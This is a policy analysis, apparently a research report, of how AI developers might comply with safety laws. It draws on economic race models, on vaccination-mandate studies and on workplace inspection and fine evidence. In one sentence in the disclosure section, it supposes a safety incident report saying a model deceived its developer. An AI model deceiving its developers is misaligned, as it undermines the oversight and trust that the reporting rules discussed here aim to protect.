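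A binding rule can therefore need less enforcement as more companies comply, because each one that does lowers the cost of compliance for the others. But under the same $10 million penalty, it is also possible that nobody complies. If every developer expects the others to ignore the law, each faces a compliance cost of $20 million and ignores it too. An early, well-publicised case against one company could change those expectations even if the fine stayed the same.

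In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their choices depended on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants were not running companies, but the result suggests that a trailing developer may be harder to persuade to develop safely than the leader.

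In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-maximising firms would restrain their AI development without a law requiring it. Each firm in their model chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capabilities, from a full pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of maximum speed. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

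Starting level with each other at the threshold, the two firms earn more by staying there than by both racing if the effective risk of disaster is greater than

(1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*)

where *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Suppose joint progress at full speed raises profits by 10% a year and safety can keep up with 60% of that speed. Racing then adds four percentage points to annual profit growth, so both firms gain from restraint if the risk is above 4% a year. They may race even so, because a firm that pulls ahead alone gains at the higher rate *α*.

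Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, the only equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing course alone) is for both firms to race. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk, only restraint is. A law would probably have the most influence at intermediate risk, where each firm needs a reason to expect restraint from the other. The model's result depends on a catastrophe hurting the firms themselves. If it mostly hurt the public and left the firms in business, they would have less reason to hold back.

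In the model, disclosure also helps sustain restraint, for reasons that have little to do with fines. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, restraint is harder to sustain because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Public information about what a company has built could reassure its competitors. The transparency reports that the American states require come too late for this, because a company may wait until release to publish them.

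Partial coverage weakens this mechanism. Suppose one popular rival is below a legal threshold or sells from a country without a similar law. The covered developer's lost sales might fall only from $16 million to $12 million, leaving its total cost of complying at $16 million, above the $10 million penalty. It would go back to breaking the law, even though the law applies to most of its competitors. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) makes this argument about countries, saying that limiting model releases would take global collective action, including cooperation with China.

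The number of competitors also affects safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, and this is when they would benefit most from a rule that bound them all. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms also shifts spending toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. An exemption that encourages many small firms to enter could have the same effect.

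These results depend on a large reward for arriving first. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 that such a reward can weaken safety incentives, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the mechanism as familiar. But Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms sometimes delay a release to learn from their rivals' experience. For such a firm, *D* is negative, and it would lose nothing from a mandatory delay.

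### Rules for model makers and for their customers

A law also has to specify which companies in the supply chain must do the safety work. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a generalist company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Each company can pay to improve the product's performance or its safety.

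The game begins when a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The generalist then invests in the model or drops out. The specialist sees the result and either invests further or drops out. If both stay in, they sell the product and share the revenue in fixed proportions. Each company anticipates what will happen later, so the generalist chooses its investment knowing how the specialist will respond.

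In the basic example, the companies split the revenue equally, the market values safety and performance equally, and the cost of each investment is its square. Without regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. A regulator might then require the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4, which is less than it reaches without regulation.

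But the generalist can now stop investing in safety altogether. The law makes the specialist go to 0.4, when it would have added only 0.25 by choice. The generalist gets its share of the revenue from that safety without paying for it. Its profit rises slightly, the specialist's falls sharply, and the final product is less safe than it was without a law. The table gives the model's results for this case and for two rules that bind both companies.

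| Minimum safety level | Generalist's safety investment | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Generalist 0.3, specialist 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| Generalist 0.5, specialist 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A stricter rule for the specialist alone would not have lowered safety. With a minimum of 0.6, the generalist still invests nothing, but the specialist has to raise the product's safety above the unregulated level. If the minimum is too high, the specialist may abandon the product. Laufer and colleagues also find that a rule for the generalist alone never backfires in this way.

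When the rule binds both companies, both can earn more. Each company bears the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so each invests too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. The generalist knows this and invests less from the start. A legal minimum for both makes the promise credible, so companies in this position might welcome a mandate to do more safety work than they would choose to do on their own.

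Laufer and colleagues prove that for any quadratic costs of this kind, some weak standards backfire, provided both companies would invest in both safety and performance without a law. To show that both companies benefit, they also assume that safety and performance don't affect each other's costs too strongly. They assume the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly, and their main analysis includes only one generalist and one specialist.

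Safety requirements do not backfire in a newer model, from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). In it, one AI model provider sells access to several competing firms, which bargain with the provider over the price. Safety depends on how much training data the companies collect for it. A weak minimum requirement for the downstream firms changes nothing, and a stronger one never lowers total investment.

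The two formal models differ in how the downstream company responds when the AI model it receives is less safe. In Laufer and colleagues' example, an unregulated specialist adds the same 0.25 of safety whatever it receives, so a legal minimum gives the generalist a new guarantee that the specialist will make up any shortfall below it. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms already raise safety to a level that is profitable for them, however little the provider has done, so a legal minimum below that level gives the provider no new reason to cut back. Which formal model is more realistic depends on how hospitals, banks and software firms respond when a supplier's AI model becomes less safe, and neither paper measures that.

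Tsoy finds that strict rules reduce profits and can drive the provider out of the market or lead firms to stop using its model. Subsidies raise safety investment without that loss, which makes them better suited to constrained companies, but the public pays for them. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers only everyday failures such as toxic output or unqualified advice, so the analysis provides little evidence about the catastrophic risks that the frontier laws address.

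The frontier laws apply mainly to general-purpose developers, and neither model predicts that safety requirements on them will backfire. The risk would be greater if a government exempted these developers and placed a modest safety duty on the businesses that use their models.

### Voluntary commitments in a race

In the models so far, more safety is better. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) allows that caution may not be worth it. In its model, two developers race toward a large prize over many rounds. In each round, a developer plays SAFE, which costs money, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and makes the developer *s* times faster. If a developer always plays UNSAFE, there is a probability *r* that its product causes a disaster and the developer loses everything it has gained.

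If both developers take risks, they finish *s* times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *r*. Taking risks is therefore better for the pair when *s* × (1 − *r*) is greater than 1, which means *r* is below 1 − 1/*s*. A single developer has another reason to take risks, because it can win the whole prize by finishing before a safe rival. In the model, developers copy whichever strategy earns more, and safe behaviour spreads without help only when *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

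With unsafe development 50% faster, these formulas give three zones:

- Below a 33% risk of disaster, developers take risks and are collectively better off for it.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if everyone were safe, but they take risks anyway.
- Above 78%, they choose safety without any intervention.

A regulator that punishes every unsafe developer helps in the middle zone but may suppress useful risk-taking in the lowest zone. It could avoid this by punishing only in the middle zone, but it would need to know the risk and the speed advantage. Han and colleagues argue that regulators usually lack this information early in a technology's life.

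The model therefore lets developers choose, before the race, whether to commit to safety. A commitment takes effect only if both sides agree to it. If a developer commits and then plays UNSAFE, its rival or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows it down. A developer that openly declines to commit faces no sanction.

Without an outside institution, the most useful strategy in the middle zone is to offer a commitment, play SAFE if the rival accepts, and punish the rival if it cheats. If the rival declines, the developer also plays UNSAFE, so declining gives the rival no head start over a slower, more careful competitor. When risk is low, most developers decline and keep innovating.

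Commitments do better than blanket punishment in two situations. At low risk, they avoid over-regulation, which is worst when punishment slows the rival a lot and the punisher little. In the lower part of the middle risk zone, they reduce unsafe behaviour, most clearly when punishment slows both equally. At higher risks, safe behaviour prevails under either system. Commitments need effective sanctions, because weak punishment lets developers promise safety and then cheat. On this model, a pledge like the Seoul commitments would be vulnerable to such cheating because it had no legal penalty.

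The case against blanket rules depends on the assumption in Han and colleagues' model that a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. If a disaster also caused the public a loss worth nine times the prize, the same calculation would put the boundary of the lowest zone at a risk of about 3% instead of 33%. That would nearly eliminate the range in which a regulator should leave unsafe developers alone, along with most of the case for letting them decline.

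California requires large developers to write their own frameworks, which resemble the model's commitments with sanctions. In the model, however, commitments are optional and all require the same SAFE behaviour, so it does not cover a developer that meets the requirement by writing a weak framework.

### When silence is cheaper than disclosure

Complying with a disclosure law costs more if the disclosed facts help somebody sue. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about California's AB 2013, a separate law that requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information. A truthful summary could help a copyright owner sue, so a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for not disclosing to the greater liability under copyright or privacy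 law.

AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement through California's unfair competition statute, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue too, but they must show they lost money because the developer failed to disclose, and they cannot collect the civil penalties. A copyright owner would usually do better to sue over the copying itself.

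As an invented example, suppose an honest summary raises the chance of losing a $500 million copyright case by two percentage points. Disclosure then costs $10 million on average, even if writing the summary costs almost nothing. A $2,500 penalty would not outweigh that, but a 5% chance of a $300 million fine would, because it costs $15 million on average.

The incentive to disclose is weakest for the developers whose disclosures would be most informative. A company that licensed all its data loses nothing by saying so, while one that copied millions of pirated books has a strong reason to stay silent. It could also publish a vague description, since AB 2013 sets no standard format. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely verify a description of training data by examining the finished model.

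The argument shows that staying silent can be rational, but not that any particular developer has done so for this reason. The same reasoning applies to reporting safety incidents, since a report that a model deceived its developer could become evidence in a lawsuit. California's public records exemption for incident reports reduces that risk.

### Values nobody has measured

The predictions depend on numbers that outsiders do not have. In the first example, a 1% chance of the $1.5 billion fine gives an expected penalty of $15 million, too little to justify spending $20 million on compliance, while a 2% chance gives $30 million, which is enough. The AI Office's enforcement record is too short to tell which figure is closer. The cost of delay is just as uncertain, and companies have a reason to exaggerate it when they lobby.

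Predictions depend as much on the choice of model as on the numbers put into it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all arms races. AI development doesn't have to work that way, and developers sometimes cooperate on safety tests. If several companies can earn good profits with similar products, a month's delay matters less and the pressure to cut corners on safety is weaker than the race models imply.

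Most of these models also assume that companies know the rules and calculate well. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines when a regulator can design a rule that makes non-compliant providers choose to stay out of the market, even though providers know more about their models than the regulator does. Its guarantees depend on providers responding rationally to expected gains and losses. No model can determine how many developers are complacent, constrained or committed, because the modeller has to supply those numbers or leave them out.

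The models also don't separate formal from substantive compliance, since most of them treat safety as a quantity the regulator can observe. Suppose a company could spend $200,000 on a polished but superficial risk assessment instead of $20 million on proper tests, and the AI Office has a 5% chance of penalising a missing assessment but only a 1% chance of penalising a superficial one. If the fine is $1.5 billion, a company minimising its expected costs would file the superficial assessment, which costs $15.2 million on average, compared with $20 million for proper testing and $75 million for filing nothing.

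## Evidence from vaccination mandates

Vaccination is one of the few fields where researchers can measure a mandate's effect. Schools and registers record who has had which vaccine, hundreds of thousands of families face the same decision every year, and neighbouring states often have different laws. When one government changes its law, researchers can estimate how much compliance the change added by comparing vaccination rates there with rates in places that kept their laws.

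### How much mandates raised uptake

California's Senate Bill 277 (SB 277), which took effect in July 2016, abolished nonmedical exemptions, so unvaccinated children needed a medical exemption to attend school. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* (Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues, 2019) compared the state with a "synthetic" California, a weighted mix of other states that had matched it before the law. By this comparison, the law raised measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine coverage among children starting kindergarten by 3.3 percentage points. Coverage had been 94.5% the year before, so the gain equalled more than half of the gap to full coverage. A separate comparison of Californian counties with counties in other states estimated a 4.3-point rise in overall vaccination.

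Counties with the lowest vaccination coverage tended to gain the most. Coverage rose by 26 points in one county but fell in 12 of the 57.

The main weakness is that the data cover only two school years after the law. California had also tightened its exemption and admission rules in 2014 and 2015, which may explain some of the gain. When Nyathi and colleagues ran the same analysis on the other states, North Dakota showed a slightly larger increase than California, and they found no new policy there to explain it. North Dakota has about 10,000 kindergarten pupils to California's 521,000, so its rate can move more easily by chance. Still, the result shows that a three-point gain can occur without a mandate.

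Australia is harder to evaluate because No Jab, No Pay applied to the whole country at once. *Convergence on Coercion*, an earlier article by Attwell and Hannah, explains that Australia had tied family payments to vaccination since 1998 but let parents register as conscientious objectors after counselling. No Jab, No Pay removed that option in 2016. Burns, Bhoyroo and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of the No Jab No Play*, reviewed ten evaluations of that policy and of related state laws, called No Jab, No Play, which restrict unvaccinated children's access to childcare and kindergarten. One analysis of the national register found that coverage of one-year-olds rose by 2 to 4% between 2014 and 2018. But coverage had been rising since 2009, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the policy's effect from that trend.

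The state laws allow a better comparison because they began at different times. Toll and Li (2022), one of the ten studies, compared states with and without such a law and found increases of around 1%. Their estimate covers only the childcare rule, not the effect of losing payments, which parents faced in every state.

*Effectiveness of Mandatory and Incentive-Based Routine Childhood Immunization Programs in Europe* (Kuznetsova, Cortassa and Trilla, 2021) reviewed 26 studies from seven countries. In Italy, first-dose measles coverage rose from 87.3% in 2016 to 93.0% in 2018, after a 2017 law extended the mandate and began to enforce it. After France extended its mandate in 2018, hepatitis B coverage rose by about 6% and MMR coverage by 3 to 4%.

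Most of these studies compare a country with itself a year or two earlier, and both countries had measles outbreaks at about the time they changed their laws. An outbreak can persuade parents to vaccinate without a mandate. In France, coverage also rose among children too old for the new mandate, so something besides the legal duty contributed to the rise, perhaps the outbreak or the publicity around the law. Germany's measles cases fell by 85.5% in 2020, the year its mandate began, but researchers there mainly credit pandemic restrictions.

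The Italian region of Veneto offers a rare comparison between places, in this case after suspending a mandate rather than introducing one. Veneto suspended its mandate for four vaccines in 2007. Between 2006 and 2016, polio coverage fell by 5.0% there and by 3.2% in Italy as a whole. Early results looked reassuring, and the larger decline became clear only in the long-term data.

The biggest reported effects come from COVID-19 vaccine passports, which people had to show to enter public venues and non-essential businesses. Nine Canadian provinces announced them in 2021. *The Dynamic and Heterogeneous Effects of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates in the USA* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that compared changes in weekly first doses across these provinces. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review by Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung (2023), puts the effect at a 66% increase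 in first doses.

That figure describes the pace of vaccination, not the share of people vaccinated, so it is not comparable with California's 3.3 points. If 1% of a province's population had been getting a first dose each week, a 66% increase would raise this to 1.66%. The weekly count also combines people who would otherwise never have been vaccinated with people who got the vaccine a month earlier than planned. And a province may announce a passport because infections are rising, and rising infections also lead people to get vaccinated.

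These studies all suggest that mandates increase uptake. For childhood vaccines, the better-controlled estimates put the increase at about one to four percentage points, in populations where more than 90% of children were already vaccinated. These estimates mostly measure the effect of closing an exemption or enforcing an existing rule, so they provide less evidence about introducing a mandate where none existed.

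### Requirements and reactance

A common objection to mandates is that pressure will make people less willing to be vaccinated. Psychologists call this response *reactance*. People who feel that a mandate restricts their freedom become motivated to restore it, for example by refusing the vaccine.

Albarracin, Jung and colleagues (2021) tested whether requiring vaccination makes people less willing to get vaccinated. Their four American studies, reported in *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*, found the opposite. In a survey of 299 people, 86% said they would get the COVID-19 vaccine if work, travel or school required it, while 68% said they would want it if they could have it free that day. Part of this gap may come from people who simply preferred to wait. The other three studies were experiments and give a cleaner comparison.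 Participants imagined an employer that either required vaccination against a new disease or left the choice to them. In the last experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 606 adults, average intention on a five-point scale was 3.59 under the requirement and 3.36 under free choice.

The difference is small, and intentions in an imagined workplace are weak evidence of what people do. But the requirement raised intentions about as much among people especially prone to reactance as among everyone else. In the last experiment, however, these people rated the benefits of vaccination lower when the employer required it. A mandate might therefore get someone vaccinated while making them think less of vaccines.

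*How a generally well-accepted measles vaccine mandate may lead to inequities* (Neufeind, Schmid-Küpke et al., 2022) describes German experiments in which participants faced one compulsory vaccination and then decided about a voluntary one. Among people with a negative attitude to vaccines, compulsion increased reactance and reduced uptake of the voluntary vaccine. These findings are compatible with the American ones because the American studies surveyed people about the vaccine their employer required, while the German experiments measured decisions about a later, voluntary vaccine.

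### Responses by type of non-complier

Vaccination registers record doses but not motives, so researchers can rarely say how many of the newly vaccinated were complacent, constrained or committed. But someone who gets vaccinated within weeks of a mandate's announcement, before any penalty applies, probably had no deep objection.

People often responded quickly to vaccination requirements during the pandemic. Nguyen and colleagues studied American states that announced mandates for health, education or state government workers, and estimate that the announcements raised first doses by 20.6% in July and August 2021. They also cite a study of COVID-19 certificates in six countries, where vaccine uptake began to rise about 20 days before the rules came into force and the effect lasted up to 40 days afterwards.

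Germany's measles mandate provides more direct evidence on complacent parents. Children in schools and kindergartens must have proof of immunity, and local health departments follow up when it is missing. Werdin and Neufeind (2024) interviewed staff from 16 departments in spring 2021 for *The implementation of a new measles vaccine mandate in Germany*. They reported that parents who had merely forgotten usually complied after the first request. Most departments had not yet imposed sanctions, so a letter or phone call was often enough.

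But some of the people who respond quickly do so because of what they would otherwise lose. *Effectiveness of vaccination mandates in improving uptake of COVID-19 vaccines* (Mello, Opel and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of American adults who got vaccinated between June and September 2021. Of these, 35% said a major reason was to take part in recreational activities that required proof of vaccination, and 19% said a major reason was their employer's requirement. A reminder without a consequence might not have persuaded them to get vaccinated.

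Neufeind and colleagues surveyed 4,863 parents six months after Germany's measles vaccination mandate took effect and asked them five factual questions about it. The government had planned a publicity campaign, but the pandemic displaced much of it. Parents with lower incomes or less education knew less about the mandate and about the vaccine. The survey shows that these parents were more likely to face a penalty under a rule they did not understand, but it does not show that they complied less.

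Burns and colleagues report that several studies in Australia found larger increases in vaccination in poorer areas, where families depend more on the payments, and smaller increases in affluent areas with low coverage. But catch-up vaccination was lower in remote areas, and practical barriers still affected poorer families most. A financial penalty can thus be very effective if a family has a clinic nearby, but otherwise may only cost them money. By contrast, *Barriers to childhood immunisation*, an analysis of a long-running study of Australian children, found that objectors tend to be richer and better educated. Supply can also limit vaccination. Denmark introduced its COVID-19 certificate while vaccines were scarce, and the study of six countries could not identify a clear effect there.

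Parents committed to refusing vaccines looked for ways around the rules. In one study that Burns and colleagues reviewed, researchers interviewed 31 non-vaccinating parents in northern New South Wales. Twenty-six said losing payments had little effect on them, because they earned too much to qualify, chose not to claim, or rarely used childcare. Others planned to share childcare with friends, work less or teach their children at home.

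Medical exemptions offered an easier way to avoid California's mandate. In the county comparison by Nyathi and colleagues, nonmedical exemptions fell by 3.9 percentage points and medical ones rose by 2.4, offsetting about three-fifths of the fall. In the statewide analysis, the offset was only about a sixth. In rural Plumas County, the share of kindergarten pupils with a medical exemption rose from 1.0% to 10.3% in two years, an increase that medical need is unlikely to explain.

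New York State abolished nonmedical exemptions in 2019 without the rise in medical exemptions seen in California. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* (Correira, Kamstra and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,632 schools outside New York City. Average coverage rose by 5.5 percentage points in private schools and 0.9 in public ones, while medical exemptions fell slightly. The study has no comparison state, and its later years overlap with the pandemic, but it offers a plausible explanation for the difference from California. New York defined medical exemptions more narrowly and required detailed documentation, whereas California's law had allowed doctors to consider reasons such as family medical history, which are not recognised grounds for avoiding a vaccine. California tightened its own rules in 2019.

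Some people who refused vaccination bought false documents. Almost all the German officials whom Werdin and Neufeind interviewed called fraudulent medical certificates a major problem. One described a doctor who charged €300 for a certificate and drew customers from hundreds of kilometres away. School and kindergarten staff often lacked the medical knowledge to question the certificates, and some health departments had instructed their staff not to challenge them.

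There is little evidence on whether repeated fines eventually lead refusers to comply. German departments expected fines of €1,000 to €2,500, and some planned to increase them for people who kept refusing, but few had reached that stage by the time of the interviews. No study appears to have followed families through a series of fines.

Some people who object strongly comply anyway. Roberts, Deml and Attwell (2023), in *'COVID Is Coming, and I'm Bloody Scared'*, interviewed 14 Western Australians with health conditions. Of the four who were hesitant about the vaccine or refused it, two refused outright and two were "coerced acceptors", who did not want the vaccine and took it only because of mandates at work. One of the coerced acceptors had had a single dose by the time of the interview. The sample is far too small to show how common this is, but it confirms that a person can be recorded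 as vaccinated without having changed their mind, and may stop complying once the pressure ends.

Stated intentions are a poor guide to how many people will refuse to comply with a mandate. In late 2021, Attwell, Roberts and Ji (2022), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates*, surveyed staff and students at the University of Western Australia. Of 2,878 respondents, 216 had not had two doses and did not say they were willing to. Nearly all of these opposed a university mandate, and many opponents said one would make them less likely to be vaccinated. They may have meant it, but people also threaten to refuse as a way of arguing against a policy. Before COVID-19 vaccines existed, surveys found up to 14% of Australians unsure or unwilling. Two-dose coverage later reached 95.9%, with mandates one of several reasons.

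### Later costs and missing data

A mandate for one vaccine could reduce uptake of others. In the German survey, parents who were angrier about the measles mandate were less likely to have had their babies vaccinated against other diseases. Each one-point increase in this anger, measured on a five-point reactance scale, was associated with half the odds of the baby having had the six-in-one infant vaccine. The association weakened but persisted after Neufeind and colleagues adjusted for confidence in vaccines and similar attitudes.

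A survey taken at one moment cannot show that the mandate caused parents to skip other vaccines, since parents who already distrusted vaccines would both resent the mandate and skip other doses. Official figures for 2020 showed no fall in coverage with the other vaccines. A few angry parents may have skipped them while others, at the doctor's for the measles vaccine, accepted more than the law required. Experiments during the pandemic had similarly mixed results. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung's review includes an American experiment in which compulsory COVID-19 vaccination raised intentions to vaccinate against chickenpox and a German one in which it lowered them.

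Abolishing exemptions can also make it harder to tell why people don't comply. Australia's childhood register recorded conscientious objectors until No Jab, No Pay began, according to *No Jab, No Pay and vaccine refusal in Australia*. The share of children aged one to six with a registered objection had risen from 1.1% in 2002 to 2.0% in 2013, as InSight+ (2023) reports. Since 2016, the register has not distinguished children whose parents refuse vaccination from those whose parents cannot reach a clinic or forgot. The government therefore lost its best means of identifying the parents whom the stronger penalty had failed to persuade. The change also ended the requirement that objectors see a health professional for counselling before registering.

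Attwell and Hannah (2026) report in *More Convergence on Coercion* that large databases list the vaccination mandates governments announced during the pandemic but usually omit how officials carried them out, which often differed considerably from what was announced. Researchers who compare countries by the text of their laws may therefore be comparing policies that were hardly enforced with policies that police and employers enforced daily. Vaccine passports also varied in design, and those that accepted a negative test instead of vaccination caused less controversy but may have done less to raise uptake.

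Attwell and Hannah also describe political effects that coverage figures don't measure. Their earlier research with colleagues on California found that childhood mandates had hardened the views of both supporters and refusers, which shaped later fights over policy. They would like to see research on how vaccination rates recovered after the pandemic in countries with and without childhood mandates. Without it, nobody can say whether a gain of three or four points lasts, or whether it outweighs any loss of trust.

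### From parents to developers

Most of the numbers above do not apply to AI developers because they measure a different kind of compliance. A nurse gives a known vaccine on a known date, and a laboratory can often check for antibodies afterwards, so a rise in vaccination coverage is substantive compliance, apart from some forged papers. The corresponding count for AI developers, the number that have published a safety framework, measures only formal compliance.

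Safety work also has to continue, because a developer must test each new model and keep its safeguards working, whereas a child who has had all the required doses has mostly finished complying. The nearest parallel is the uptake of later doses, where the evidence is less encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues found that mandate announcements had no significant effect on second doses, although two months is a short time to detect one. At the University of Western Australia, about 9% of respondents who had had two doses were unsure about or unwilling to have a third. A developer's first report under a new law may likewise be a poor guide to how well it complies in later reports.

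The small number of developers also rules out the method behind the Californian estimate, because researchers cannot combine data from other companies into a close match for Google.

Because of their wealth, developers resemble Australia's affluent vaccine objectors more than the families who depended on the government payments tied to vaccination. The Australian results therefore support penalties that grow with revenue or restrict market access, but they come from households and can't show how large the penalties should be.

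Developers can also change the rule or escape it more easily than parents can. Parents lobby and sue too, and Mello and colleagues warn that people may delay compliance if they expect a court to strike down a mandate. But a large company can pay for years of litigation by itself and negotiate over a bill before it passes. Mello and colleagues note that the American areas with the lowest vaccination rates were the least likely to adopt mandates. The same could happen with AI if reluctant developers moved to places without safety laws, or if the governments that hosted them declined to pass any.

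Families in the vaccination studies do not compete as developers do, since a family does not lose income when its neighbours skip a vaccine. The studies therefore cannot show how many developers would comply if their rivals also had to.

Reactance is an individual emotion, and it is unclear what it would mean for a company. A founder may feel it and have the power to act on it, but in most companies lawyers, engineers and investors also influence the decision. The German concern about voluntary vaccines could still apply without reactance. A safety team with a fixed budget might drop a useful voluntary test to pay for a required report, though the vaccination research does not test this.

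The finding about exemptions applies best to AI law, because it depends on how easy exemptions are to get and who decides whether someone qualifies. Medical exemptions rose in California, which let doctors accept broad reasons, but not in New York, which narrowed the definition and asked for documents. AI developers can similarly redact the documents they publish under SB 53, or argue under the EU rules that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. A developer that wants to avoid a duty will probably try these options before openly defying the law. If redactions increase after a law takes effect, regulators should consider whether companies are substituting one form of non-compliance for another.

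Reminders should also work on complacent developers, though less dramatically than they did on German parents. Few frontier developers can be unaware of the main laws, so a useful reminder would have to be about a particular duty. Penalties can't supply the experts that constrained developers lack, just as they can't supply clinics for constrained families.

AI safety laws cause a loss of information much like the loss of Australia's objection data. Before the laws, a company that published no safety framework stood out. Once every large developer must publish one, reluctant companies will publish documents that resemble everyone else's, and outsiders will find it harder to tell which developers would stop publishing if they could. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice preserves some of this information, since Meta's public refusal to sign shows an objection that a minimal but complete filing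 would have hidden.

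## Evidence from inspections, audits and reporting duties in other industries

Factories and drug companies resemble AI developers more closely than parents do, because they have lawyers and competitors and deal with the same regulator for years. Researchers have measured how such organisations respond when an inspector visits, a regulator fines a nearby company, or a legal deadline passes without a penalty. The researchers rarely recorded motives, so the best clue to why a company was not complying is usually the kind of pressure that changed its behaviour.

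### Inspections

The most reliable evidence on inspections comes from workplaces that regulators picked at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. These estimates are imprecise because of the sample size, and the true fall in injury rates could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. The study found no evidence that inspected employers lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

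The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a similar lottery among workplaces with unusually high injury rates. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Serious injuries fell by 4% at workplaces that OSHA drew in the lottery and inspected, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates the reduction at 9% over five years.

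The two federal estimates probably differ partly because OSHA also inspected some of the comparison group. Within three years, it had inspected 24% of the workplaces not drawn in the lottery, which makes inspections look less effective unless researchers correct for it. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, which may be justified even if the lower estimate is right, but neither estimate is large enough to suggest that inspections greatly change an employer.

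Inspections may work partly because some employers have overlooked problems that are cheap to fix. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it inspected but did not fine. Plants fined less than $100 per worker went on to employ about 5% more people than the unfined plants and were about half as likely to close. Plants that received larger fines employed about 1% fewer people than the unfined plants and were 70% more likely to close.

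Watson's explanation is that the small fines often concerned repairs that would have paid for themselves, while the large ones concerned hazards that were expensive to remove. Builders can largely prevent lead poisoning by washing contaminated clothing, and the average fine for a lead violation is $12 per worker. Protection from methylene chloride, another chemical common on building sites, requires costly air filtration, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker. The same firm could neglect lead out of complacency but weigh the fine against the cost of compliance when dealing with methylene chloride. However, Watson did not observe managers' reasons, and the matching may have missed differences between the plants.

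This is an argument for inspecting AI developers as well as reading their documents. If a complacent developer had no procedure for reporting incidents, an inspector who asked to see one would soon find out. The American state laws do not provide for routine inspections, although Illinois will require audits from 2028. In Europe, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

The AI Office has far fewer companies to cover than OSHA. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) reports that OSHA can visit less than 1% of the roughly 8 million workplaces under its jurisdiction. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. The AI Office could probably visit every frontier developer each year, so a lack of expertise is more likely to limit it than the number of visits it can make.

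### Fines and publicity

A fine can change the behaviour of companies that were not fined. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills, using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the data include violations that no inspector saw. Regulators in 23 jurisdictions inspected these mills 2,132 times but imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

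In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across all the mills in the state. Almost all of this drop came from mills in general responding to the regulator's new reputation, and the researchers could not detect any extra effect on the mill that was fined. Violations were already uncommon, so the absolute reduction was small. If 2 mills in 100 break their limits each month, a two-thirds reduction prevents a little over one violation a month among those 100 mills. In the second year, the reduction shrank to about 27%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

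Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect on other mills. Regulators issued only 44 of them, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect anywhere near as large as that of a fine. This suggests that mills responded to fines because they learned something about their own chance of being fined, and not because they had forgotten their duties, since a formal order should have been enough to remind them. In the deterrence condition described earlier, *p* is a company's estimate, which it can revise when the regulator punishes another company.

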